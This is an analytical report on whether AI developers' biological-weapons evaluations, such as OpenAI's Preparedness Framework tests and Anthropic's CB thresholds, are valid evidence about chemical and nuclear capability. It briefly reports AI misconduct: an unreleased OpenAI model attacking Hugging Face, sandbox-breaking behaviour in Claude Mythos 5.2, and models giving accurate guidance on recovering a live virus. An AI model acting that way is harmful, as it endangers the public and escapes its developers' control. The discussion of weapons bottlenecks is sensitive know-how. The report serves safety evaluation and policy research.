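# Biological weapons evaluations of AI models as evidence about chemical and nuclear capability

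## How biology tests are used to judge other weapons

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction. Policy documents call these weapons CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and a deliberately spread pathogen is a biological one. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material, while a nuclear weapon gets its energy from a nuclear chain reaction.

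Most of the testing that AI developers do for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns biology. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each issue a single verdict covering both biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI has written that it relies on biological tests to reach its verdict. These verdicts do not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. Much of what the public knows about AI and chemical weapons is therefore inferred from biology.

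### The terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. It can be as simple as a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory mistakes or as elaborate as a supervised trial in which volunteers attempt a laboratory procedure with access to a chatbot. The tester wants to measure the model's capability, meaning what it can do at its best, whether or not it would normally do it. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it, so a tester who counts the refusal as a failure measures the model's safety training instead of its capability.

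Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. In an invented example, if 10 of 100 novices complete a procedure using a search engine and 25 of 100 complete it using a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model could answer every exam question correctly and still give no uplift if novices fail because of problems that correct answers don't solve.

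A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. For example, a company might promise to restrict any model that can guide a beginner through making a known weapon, and then use evaluations to test whether a new model can do so. Evaluators rule a model in when they conclude that it has reached the threshold, and rule it out when they conclude that it has not. These conclusions need different evidence. An easy quiz can rule a model out, because a model that fails textbook questions is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through difficult practical work. The same quiz cannot rule a model in, because a model with a perfect score might still give poor advice in the lab.

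The proxy domain is the field that evaluators test, and the target domain is the field about which they draw a conclusion without testing it directly. When a developer tests a model on virology and then draws a conclusion about nerve agents, virology is the proxy and chemical weapons are the target. Transfer occurs when the proxy predicts correctly, for instance when chemists later test the same model and reach the conclusion that the virology scores suggested.

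### OpenAI's single category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states the inference most explicitly. It lists the dangers the company tests for and the steps it takes when a model crosses a threshold. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, has three Tracked Categories, the areas OpenAI measures whenever it deploys a model the framework covers. They are cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, and "Biological and Chemical", so chemical weapons have no category of their own.

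OpenAI sets two thresholds within the category. A model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The help must go beyond what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as one comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's list. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement.

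OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and if a model reaches Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The High threshold names chemical weapons alongside biological ones, but the only examples under Critical are biological. A new chemical threat could presumably still count as a "highly dangerous novel threat vector".

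In footnote 5, attached to the category's name, OpenAI commits to building safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons. It puts biological evaluations first because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it treats their results as "indicators" of whether a model has reached either threshold for the category as a whole. Severity is a reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show how closely a biology score follows chemical skill.

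Under the footnote, OpenAI uses the biological test results to classify a model's chemical capability as well, with no chemical test behind the decision. If the biological tests point to High, OpenAI applies the High safeguards to chemical requests too, which could burden users with safeguards that the model's chemistry did not call for. If the results are low, the chemical half of the category stays below High, so OpenAI could miss a model that is strong in chemistry and weak in biology.

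### Why nuclear weapons have a different status

Nuclear and radiological capability is not in the Tracked Categories at all. OpenAI puts it among the Research Categories, areas that do not yet meet its conditions for tracking but in which it wants to develop threat models and better measurements. A threat model, in this usage, is a worked-out account of who would do what harm and how the AI model would help them. An area has to meet five conditions before OpenAI tracks it:

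- It must be plausible. Someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm, which for OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- It must be measurable. OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- It must be severe, in that at least one believable threat model ends in harm on that scale.
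- The harm must be net new. Nobody could bring it about at that scale, or at that cost, or with that kind of actor, using the tools of about 2021.
- The harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. People feel it at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the event has happened.

The entry for nuclear and radiological capability covers models that meaningfully enable someone to create a radiological threat, and models that enable or greatly speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, while the people involved stay undetected. It sets no High or Critical level. If a model showed signs of either ability, OpenAI expects to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, allowing for the handling of classified information.

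OpenAI gave fuller reasons in May 2026 in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote largely to satisfy new laws. The document serves as the company's published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as its public summary under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, lists CBRN as a single risk. OpenAI does the same in its list of four risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

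Although OpenAI groups these weapons under the single heading of CBRN, it keeps the division from its earlier framework. It builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and it again prioritises biological evaluations because biological threats are potentially more severe. OpenAI says that a working nuclear weapon requires considerable classified information and expertise, and that there are also physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium) and specialised equipment. Because of the legal controls and the resources required, it says, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside of a classified context". OpenAI plans to keep developing threat models and to consult national security bodies on how to assess the risk.

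This reasoning bears most directly on measurability, one of the five conditions. A company without access to classified knowledge cannot easily write or score the test. The tiers that OpenAI uses to grade CBRN risk reflect this gap. The lowest tier covers models that add little to public information or give minor help to experts. The middle tier repeats the wording of High, and the top tier that of Critical. None of the three descriptions mentions a nuclear or radiological weapon. The new document also has a lower threshold for harm than the earlier one, since it covers any risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

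### The tests behind a verdict of High

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, and it shows which tests the developer's verdicts are based on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model that the company released in September 2026. Its chapter "Biological and Chemical Capabilities" repeats the reasoning of footnote 5 almost word for word and then lists the evaluations. The four tests for High and the four current tests for Critical are all biological.

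| Test | What the model has to do | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For High* | | | |
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | Answer 322 questions on problems in virology laboratories | 31% | 55.78% (63.11%) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Repair errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% (45.37%) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer 60 questions on practical know-how in biology | 80% | 63.33% (90.00%) |
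| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished biology protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% (63.46%) |
| *For Critical* | | | |
| AAV packaging | Predict how well variants of a virus shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 function | Predict how small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 screen | Predict and rank cell entry from laboratory measurements | 0.75 | 0.45 |
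| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Predict mutations in viruses that infect bacteria | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

The figures in brackets are the scores after OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. It does so because Astra's safety training makes it decline many of the questions, so a plain score would understate its capability. The adjustment changes the result on the test of tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing. Astra's plain score on that test is below the threshold and its adjusted score is above it. For the last three tests, the table gives the better result from either the release model or a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse.

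OpenAI based its thresholds for High capability on human experts' scores. It gave the questions on published protocols to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience, and set the threshold at their 80th-percentile score. It did the same with 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench. The virology threshold comes from a test of 36 virologists, recruited by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI calls its thresholds for Critical capability preliminary and says they were difficult to set. It relied on internal discussion and, for the three new tests, on a survey of 14 outside experts.

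OpenAI chose these tests because it believes that learning to work in a laboratory, especially the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting involved, is one of the main obstacles to a novice completing a weapon. It also drew on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous help from a model, as well as outside testing and earlier laboratory studies of uplift. SecureBio's tests of early versions of Astra were also in biology, covering virology, human pathogens and longer tasks that the model carried out on its own.

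Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for High. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It also suspects that two of the tests are saturated, meaning that recent models score too well for the tests to tell them apart. Astra passed none of the four thresholds for Critical, so OpenAI kept the safeguards for High. Both conclusions apply to the whole category, which includes chemical weapons.

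OpenAI says in its governance framework that, as a precaution, it has sometimes treated models as past a threshold because it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence that they had reached it. Some evaluations help to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a strong result on them does not prove that it has. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity, following the approach it adopted in 2025 when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. OpenAI can therefore rate a model High for chemical weapons because it cannot rule out High in biology and extends that rating to chemistry.

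### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic also groups chemical and biological weapons together, as CB. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it describes a model with CB-1 capabilities as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A model reaches the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, when it can functionally replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing them. CB-1 resembles OpenAI's High fairly closely, since both are about beginners and known weapons. CB-2 differs more from OpenAI's Critical, which a model reaches if it can enable an expert to develop something new or do the whole job alone, rather than if it can replace the expert on a team.

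Anthropic has treated all its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that none crossed the CB-2 threshold, with varying confidence. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, it called the CB-2 judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic reached the same verdicts for Claude Opus 5, assessed that model's chemical and biological risk as no higher than that of Mythos 5, and applied the same ASL-3 protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. It also reached these verdicts for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

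Anthropic's evidence for these verdicts is more mixed than OpenAI's. Outside reviewers who worked from the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2. In their reading, the finding rests mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. The work may have involved fewer than ten experts. Three of them gave feedback on how much the model helped with chemical weapons and how feasible the results were. Anthropic therefore does test chemistry directly, but on a small scale and by personal judgment.

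The reviewers' detailed criticism of the automated part concerns biology. In one task the model has to analyse and design sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The people it was compared with had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour budget for its tools and one million tokens, the units of text that models process. The reviewers priced those tokens at $50 and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the score may understate what the model can do. They also noted that Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026. It had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, they added, although outside parties had received a near-final version of the model to study other risks. They advised enlisting more experts and building automated tests for the bottlenecks in both chemical and biological weapons.

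### Google DeepMind and the reports of spring 2025

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tested for chemistry with a written exam, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The paper compares OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. It checks each benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, against STREAM, a published reporting standard. For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers judged each criterion separately, then all three settled the differences. They also sent the results to the companies for comment.

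These tests are usually labeled "ChemBio", but only one of the twelve benchmarks and benchmark variants that Reed and colleagues list contains chemical questions. It is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice set that appears in Google's report. The rest cover virology, laboratory protocols in biology, DNA and protein sequences, and knowledge of biological weapons. Google reported six written tests, and only the chemical part of WMDP covered chemistry. The other five were the biological part of WMDP, a virology test, and three sets of questions on laboratory biology.

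Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but gave no human scores, so readers could see progress but could not tell how much the scores meant. Reed and colleagues added human experts' results from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough in places because the virologists took a harder version of their test than the model did.

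The easier version of a test can hide a real difference in ability between models. OpenAI's report on o3 used a form of the virology test in which the model picks one right answer from a list, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models on the harder form, in which they had to find every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

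None of the three reports included a sample question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or gave concrete conditions under which the developer would have given up its conclusion. For 16 of the standard's 23 criteria, at least one report fully or partly met the requirement. Reed and colleagues covered only benchmarks, leaving out red-teaming and trials with people, so their count would not include chemical work of that kind, such as Anthropic's expert sessions.

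### Verdicts on the newest models

The flagship models have changed several times since those reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and both are High in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. They share one underlying model, but Fable, the publicly available version, has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes those safeguards but gives no verdict on CB-1 or CB-2. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to the older Opus 5. The filters block about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version's did, and Anthropic considers them as robust as before.

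The table sets out the verdicts that OpenAI and Anthropic have attached to their recent flagships.

| Model | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Kind of test behind the verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | High | High, in a joint verdict with biology | No verdict reported | No tests reported | InfoCity |
| GPT-6 Astra | High, below Critical | High, below Critical, inferred from biology | No threshold; a Research Category | Question sets and prediction tasks, all biological | OpenAI |
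| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, below CB-2, with some uncertainty | Same joint verdict | Outside CB-1 and CB-2 | Red-teaming in both fields, three experts on chemistry; automated tasks in biology | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, below CB-2 | Same joint verdict | Outside CB-1 and CB-2 | Comparison of overall risk with Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1, below CB-2, a less clear judgment | Same joint verdict | Outside CB-1 and CB-2 | No breakdown by field | Anthropic |

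### Revisions since August 2026

Both companies have been changing the documents these verdicts come from. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates to 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to Astra's approach to a critical threshold in cybersecurity and estimated that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. In the breach, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider tightening of its standards.

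OpenAI kept applying the rule about biology after the announcement. In the GPT-6 Astra card, published about two weeks later on 3 September, it used what it called its current Preparedness Framework, with the joint category and with biological tests as the indicators for it. The verdicts on GPT-6.2 in November still grouped biology and chemistry together. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it handles models from training to release through alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

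Anthropic's policy has changed more in how it treats the weapons themselves. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, reached version 3.0 in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the new version gives less weight to yes-or-no capability thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models as well as a system card for each new one. It revised the policy again in August, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes. The system cards' short descriptions of CB-2 also differ, which may reflect these revisions or be a coincidence. The descriptions for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 refer to synthesising novel weapons, while the one for Mythos 5.1 refers to replacing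 rare experts. Each version still uses one threshold for both biological and chemical weapons.

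## The argument from shared laboratory skills

The most plausible reason to expect a biology score to be evidence about chemistry is that the two fields require the same laboratory skills. OpenAI begins to make this argument in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a post about its safety plans, where it writes that "the same underlying capabilities" drive scientific progress and could help someone make a biological weapon. Its examples are reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments, so it counts a chemical skill among those that matter for biological weapons.

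Written out in full, the argument has four premises, and the last should follow from the other three:

1. Biology evaluations measure skills such as troubleshooting protocols, planning syntheses and combining the findings of many papers.
2. These skills are general, so a model that has them in biology also has them in chemistry.
3. They are the skills that a would-be maker of chemical weapons lacks.
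4. A model's biology score therefore tracks its chemical capability.

OpenAI has not set out its reasoning in this form, but a chemical verdict that depends on biology tests needs something close to it.

### What the biology tests measure

Troubleshooting is the easiest skill in the first premise to defend, because most of the tests consist of it. Several are based on LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. In its ProtocolQA questions, the question writer inserts a mistake into a published experimental procedure, describes the bad result that would follow, and asks how to fix the procedure. These questions were multiple-choice, but OpenAI's open-ended version requires the model to answer without a list of options. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the median score among the scientists who tried that version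 was 42%.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor with 125 protocol questions. Experts change a detail of a protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail, and the model has to name the single error. The Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI uses as its virology test for its High capability level, tests the same skill on experiments with viruses and includes images as well as text.

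OpenAI wrote two more tests, both of practical experience that the published literature lacks. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out 52 procedures they had used. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each about an experiment that fails because of a realistic mistake. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, on the second test, which covers tacit knowledge. A person could answer its questions only by tracking down a paper's authors, knowing people in the field or having tried the procedure.

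A chemist would recognise the form of nearly all these questions, since tracing a bad result to its cause is routine in any laboratory, but the content is mostly foreign to chemistry. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) includes a breakdown that allows a rough count. Its 149 tasks come from changes that working scientists made to published protocols on Benchling, a software platform for laboratories. They include auditing a plan, interpreting a measurement, troubleshooting and record-keeping, all of which are ordinary work for a chemist. But only 37 tasks have subjects near chemistry, even on a generous count: 32 on protein biochemistry and purification, four on preparing media and reagents, and one on chemical synthesis. The other 112 concern cells, genes, microbes, tissue and staining.

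The premise is weakest for synthesis planning, which in chemistry means choosing a series of reactions that leads from available materials to the desired molecule. None of OpenAI's four tests for High covers synthesis planning or literature research. LABBench2 has hundreds of tasks on finding and reading papers, patents and clinical trials, but its nearest equivalent to synthesis planning is a set of 14 tasks on designing a complete procedure for cloning DNA.

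Wider sets of tests can have the same gap. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a code-writing model that Meta released for anyone to download. Its "Chemical & Biological" section lists ten tests, but only the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice set that Google also used, has chemical questions. Meta describes the whole assessment as covering two capability domains "in biology", yet it concludes that the release was unlikely to add to the risk of people with low or moderate skill acquiring biological or chemical weapons.

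Good test design can widen the gap. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) set out to build a better test for bacterial weapons. They argued that existing tests neglect important parts of an attack that are not strictly biological, such as choosing a target and keeping the plan secret. They and their volunteers wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The team then cut the list to 1,361, partly by setting aside for other tests the questions about terrorism in general, such as how to communicate covertly. This makes sense for a test meant to reflect biological threats specifically, but the general questions were the ones whose answers would have applied unchanged to a chemical attack.

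Defenders of the premise can drop synthesis planning from their argument and say that troubleshooting is enough, because it is the skill novices need most and the tests measure it thoroughly. This reply has some force for OpenAI's High threshold but none for Critical, because the current Critical tests contain no troubleshooting and little else that carries over to making a chemical.

### Which skills carry over

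The claim that laboratory skills are general is true of some skills and false of others. The table sorts the main ones.

| Skill | Status | Where biology tests cover it | What chemistry requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining papers | Shared | LABBench2's literature tasks | The same skill with different sources |
| Diagnosing a failed experiment | Shared | ProtocolQA, Virology Capabilities Test, TroubleshootingBench | The same reasoning, plus knowledge of how reactions fail |
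| Auditing a plan before starting | Shared | BenchBench-Protocol | The same skill, with different hazards |
| Reading instrument data | Partly shared | Images of cells, gels and figures from papers | Spectra and other traces that identify a compound |
| Purifying a product | Partly shared | Protein purification in BenchBench-Protocol | Separating small molecules from by-products |
| Planning a reaction route | Particular to chemistry | Not covered | Choosing reactions that work in sequence |
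| Scaling up a reaction | Particular to chemistry | Not covered | Foreseeing how a process changes with size |
| Judging volatility and stability | Particular to chemistry | Not covered | Predicting how a substance behaves outside the flask |

The best evidence that laboratory skills are general comes from BenchBench-Protocol. Sivakumar and colleagues tested nine models and found that they differed "in overall level rather than in profile", with no model especially suited to one area of laboratory work. Claude Opus 5 led with 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. If a model's skill in cloning predicts its skill in protein purification, it may also predict its skill in organic chemistry. The benchmark provides little support for that inference, though, because it contains only one task in chemical synthesis. Staining and imaging were an exception even within biology. Claude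 and the GPT models did especially well on them compared with open models, possibly because they handle images better, so a skill that only some tasks require can give models different profiles. A direct test would require scores in biology and chemistry from the same models.

Recent chemistry tests point to abilities that general laboratory skills may not include. *ChemDeduce* (2026) asked models to identify 200 unknown chemicals in a simulated laboratory by choosing experiments, interpreting the results and revising their hypotheses. Leading models wrote plausible experimental plans but struggled to choose informative experiments and interpret the results. *From Answers to States* (2026) used rule-based software to check the intermediate steps of models' chemical reasoning on 5,620 problems. The models often wrote well-organised reasoning that failed these checks, especially when they had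 to keep track of a molecule or a reaction over several steps. This suggests that they may also struggle with route planning, in which each reaction starts from the product of the last.

These results count against generality only if the weakness is specific to chemistry, and it may not be. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively well at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion, and worse when they had to judge which approach an expert would think best. *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decisions based on images and procedures, addresses a similar concern, that a model can spot an abnormal result without finding the right explanation or response. Models may be worse at running an experiment than at answering questions about one, whatever the field. In that case, both the skills and the gaps in them are general. The objection still holds for the skills at the bottom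 of the table, which biology tests don't measure.

Toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, are hard to sort this way. Both of the weapons treaties cited in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cover them. The biological convention has "Toxin Weapons" in its title, and the chemical convention defines a toxic chemical by its effect on living things, whatever its origin. Producing a toxin may take biological skills such as growing an organism, while purifying it is closer to biochemistry. Once released, a toxin behaves like a chemical because it can't reproduce or spread from person to person.

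The argument from shared skills is strongest for toxins, which can make the general argument look stronger than it is. If a developer counts toxins as chemical weapons, biology tests do predict part of chemical capability. If it counts them as biological, the chemical category consists mainly of synthetic compounds such as nerve agents, for which route planning and scaling up matter most and biology tests are least informative. A joint category hides this difference, because a model could be rated on its toxin-related skills and the same rating would also cover nerve agents.

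### A chemist's case for separate tests

In a 2026 essay, a chemist who has worked on language models accepts most of the overlap in the table but rejects shared evaluation. The chemist, who has done both laboratory and computational work, notes that biologists and chemists borrow each other's instruments and methods. In both fields, a model can look up hazard data in structured databases, and much of the useful evidence comes as images or instrument traces instead of text. People who build tests can therefore share tools and methods across the two fields. However, the chemist rejects the assumption that a biologist's test for biological weapons also covers chemical ones.

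The first reason is that a pathogen can multiply after release, whereas the harm from a chemical depends on how much someone has made and released. Producing a compound industrially is a different problem from making a trace of it in a laboratory, so the author wants tests of whether a model can help with scaling up. There is little reason to include that question in a test built around pathogens.

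The author's other main point is that chemical tests need a different subject from biological tests, which can often start from a named strain or toxin. The danger of a chemical depends on the compound, its precursors, the reaction, the conditions, the quantity and the intended use. A quiz on several hundred dangerous substances would therefore reveal little about risk, because a model can know that a compound is poisonous without being able to plan its synthesis or work out why a reaction failed. If biologists write most of the joint tests, the author expects the questions to focus on pathogens and miss the failures peculiar to chemistry.

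People who defend the current priorities reply that no chemical attack could match the worst pandemic. The author grants that a pandemic could do more harm but says the argument doesn't depend on the comparison. This seems right, since severity only determines which test should come first. The essay's weakness is that it offers professional judgment but no scores. Someone could agree that chemistry has its own failure modes and still expect the models that lead in biology to also lead in chemistry.

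Separate testing is at least feasible. *K-Bench* (2026) identifies ChemReason-Bench, which tests step-by-step reasoning in organic synthesis, as chemistry's counterpart to the biological protocol tests. In 2023, OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4 separately on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how limited a separate chemical test can be. The Beam model's developers assessed its biological risk using knowledge tests, tests in which the model acted on its own, refusal rates and evidence of uplift in people. For chemical weapons, they used the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its questions cover synthesis, procurement, purification and deployment, which biology tests omit, but they are multiple choice. The developers caution that higher accuracy alone doesn't demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical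 weapons. Although the test covers chemistry, it may measure less of the relevant ability than a good biology troubleshooting test would.

### What a would-be weapons maker lacks

Shared skills matter for chemical weapons only if a lack of those skills stops people from making the weapons. The case that it does depends largely on the idea of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a writer at the University of Virginia, traces this idea to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. In 1945 Hayek, an economist, used it to explain how buyers and sellers act on local understanding that they can't fully put into words. Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists depend on know-how passed on through practice and tradition, as well as on written methods.

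*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which AI may affect differently. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and AI assistants may hardly affect it. Weak tacit knowledge consists of adjustments that people could put into words but have not properly documented. Communal knowledge combines several specialisms, which normally takes a team. A model trained on a wide range of text could help with the last two. None of these definitions is specific to biology, and all three kinds of knowledge exist in chemistry laboratories too.

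The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, states that general-purpose models can troubleshoot laboratory errors and provide some tacit knowledge. It cites experts who argue that these models make biological or chemical weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does, but it illustrates the steps involved only for biological weapons. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center consider lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk, and they too are writing about biology.

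Critics object that the bottleneck may instead be getting materials, producing enough of the weapon or delivering it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) responds to a version of this objection for biology, where critics had said that reagents and equipment were the real obstacle. It gives three reasons for testing knowledge anyway. Laboratory automation, outsourcing and community laboratories may remove the physical bottlenecks, some knowledge helps people get around them, and knowing about more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain.

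The first of these reasons doesn't apply well to chemical weapons. Cheaper and more accessible laboratories would help a chemist as much as a biologist, but they wouldn't remove the legal controls on precursors. The other two reasons apply to both fields, but they show only that knowledge adds to the risk. The third premise holds only if knowledge is what is most often missing.

### One man's explosives as evidence about viruses

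*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025) for the research organisation RAND, makes the most developed argument against the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier. It reasons from chemistry to biological weapons, the opposite direction from OpenAI. Its main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training, but he learned from online sources and carried out several difficult chemical syntheses by himself.

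Brent and McKelvey argue that Breivik succeeded at technical work that experts would expect to require an apprenticeship, and that his operations were easily more complex than the molecular biology and cell culture in work with animal viruses. Past efforts to document how scientists build pathogens suggest to them that people can put that work into words too. They divide technical success into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, which language models can describe. To check this, they talked with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that safety assessments underestimate the risk because these assessments treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. In their June 2025 working paper, they called for better benchmarks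 but warned that the time for meaningful action may already have passed.

Breivik's case refutes the claim that nobody without training could ever complete a demanding synthesis alone. But what matters for policy is the share of those who try that will succeed, and one success can't establish that. If, hypothetically, 200 untrained people with similar motives attempted something comparable and one succeeded, tacit knowledge would be a formidable barrier, yet that success would look exactly like Breivik's. People who fail early or give up rarely leave detailed records, so a search for cases tends to find the successes.

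*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* describes how Breivik repeatedly had to work around practical constraints, choose among alternatives and troubleshoot unexpected problems. He seems to have acquired practical know-how through trial and error, without a teacher. His case is worrying, but it is evidence that a determined person can learn tacit knowledge, not that a person can succeed without it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from chemistry to biology, which rests on a comparison of complexity. One kind of work can be more complex than another and still be poor preparation for it. Keeping cells alive and free of contamination takes habits that an explosives maker never needs, and a contaminated culture may show no sign of trouble for days. Even within chemistry, an explosive is a conventional weapon, so the case is evidence about a novice's ability to carry out syntheses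 but not about the special problems of chemical weapons. The conversations with models add evidence that the models can describe virus work accurately, but laboratory trials are needed to test whether a novice could follow the descriptions.

The case is also hard to use as evidence about AI, because Breivik did all of this in 2011 with a search engine. If the internet was enough for him, a model may give little uplift to someone equally determined. Brent and McKelvey could answer that a model would allow more people to succeed, including those with less patience or time. That is plausible, but Breivik's case offers no evidence for it.

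Brent and McKelvey's paper supports one premise of the argument from biology to chemistry and undermines another. If laboratory competence in chemistry predicts competence in biology, then the skills are general, as the second premise requires. But if tacit knowledge is not a barrier, then the tests OpenAI designed to measure it target the wrong obstacle, and the third premise fails in its usual form. The conflict is partly about the definition of "tacit". Brent and McKelvey hold that knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it, so they would not count the undocumented adjustments that *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* classes as weak tacit knowledge. According to both papers, a model can supply such adjustments. The remaining disagreement is about how often a lack of bodily skill stops a novice, and neither Breivik's case nor a written test can settle that.

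### From shared skills to a shared score

Even if biology tests measure the general skills that novices lack, a biology score could still be a poor guide to chemical capability, because it adds together answers that depend on different abilities. Ackerman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that answer 100 questions in ten groups of ten. The first answers four questions correctly in every group and scores 40. The second answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the rest, and scores 50. Anyone who needs help with the other five groups would get more from the first model, despite its lower score. If the second model's five groups were all about cells and genes, and the other five tested troubleshooting, it would have the better biology score but probably be worse at chemistry.

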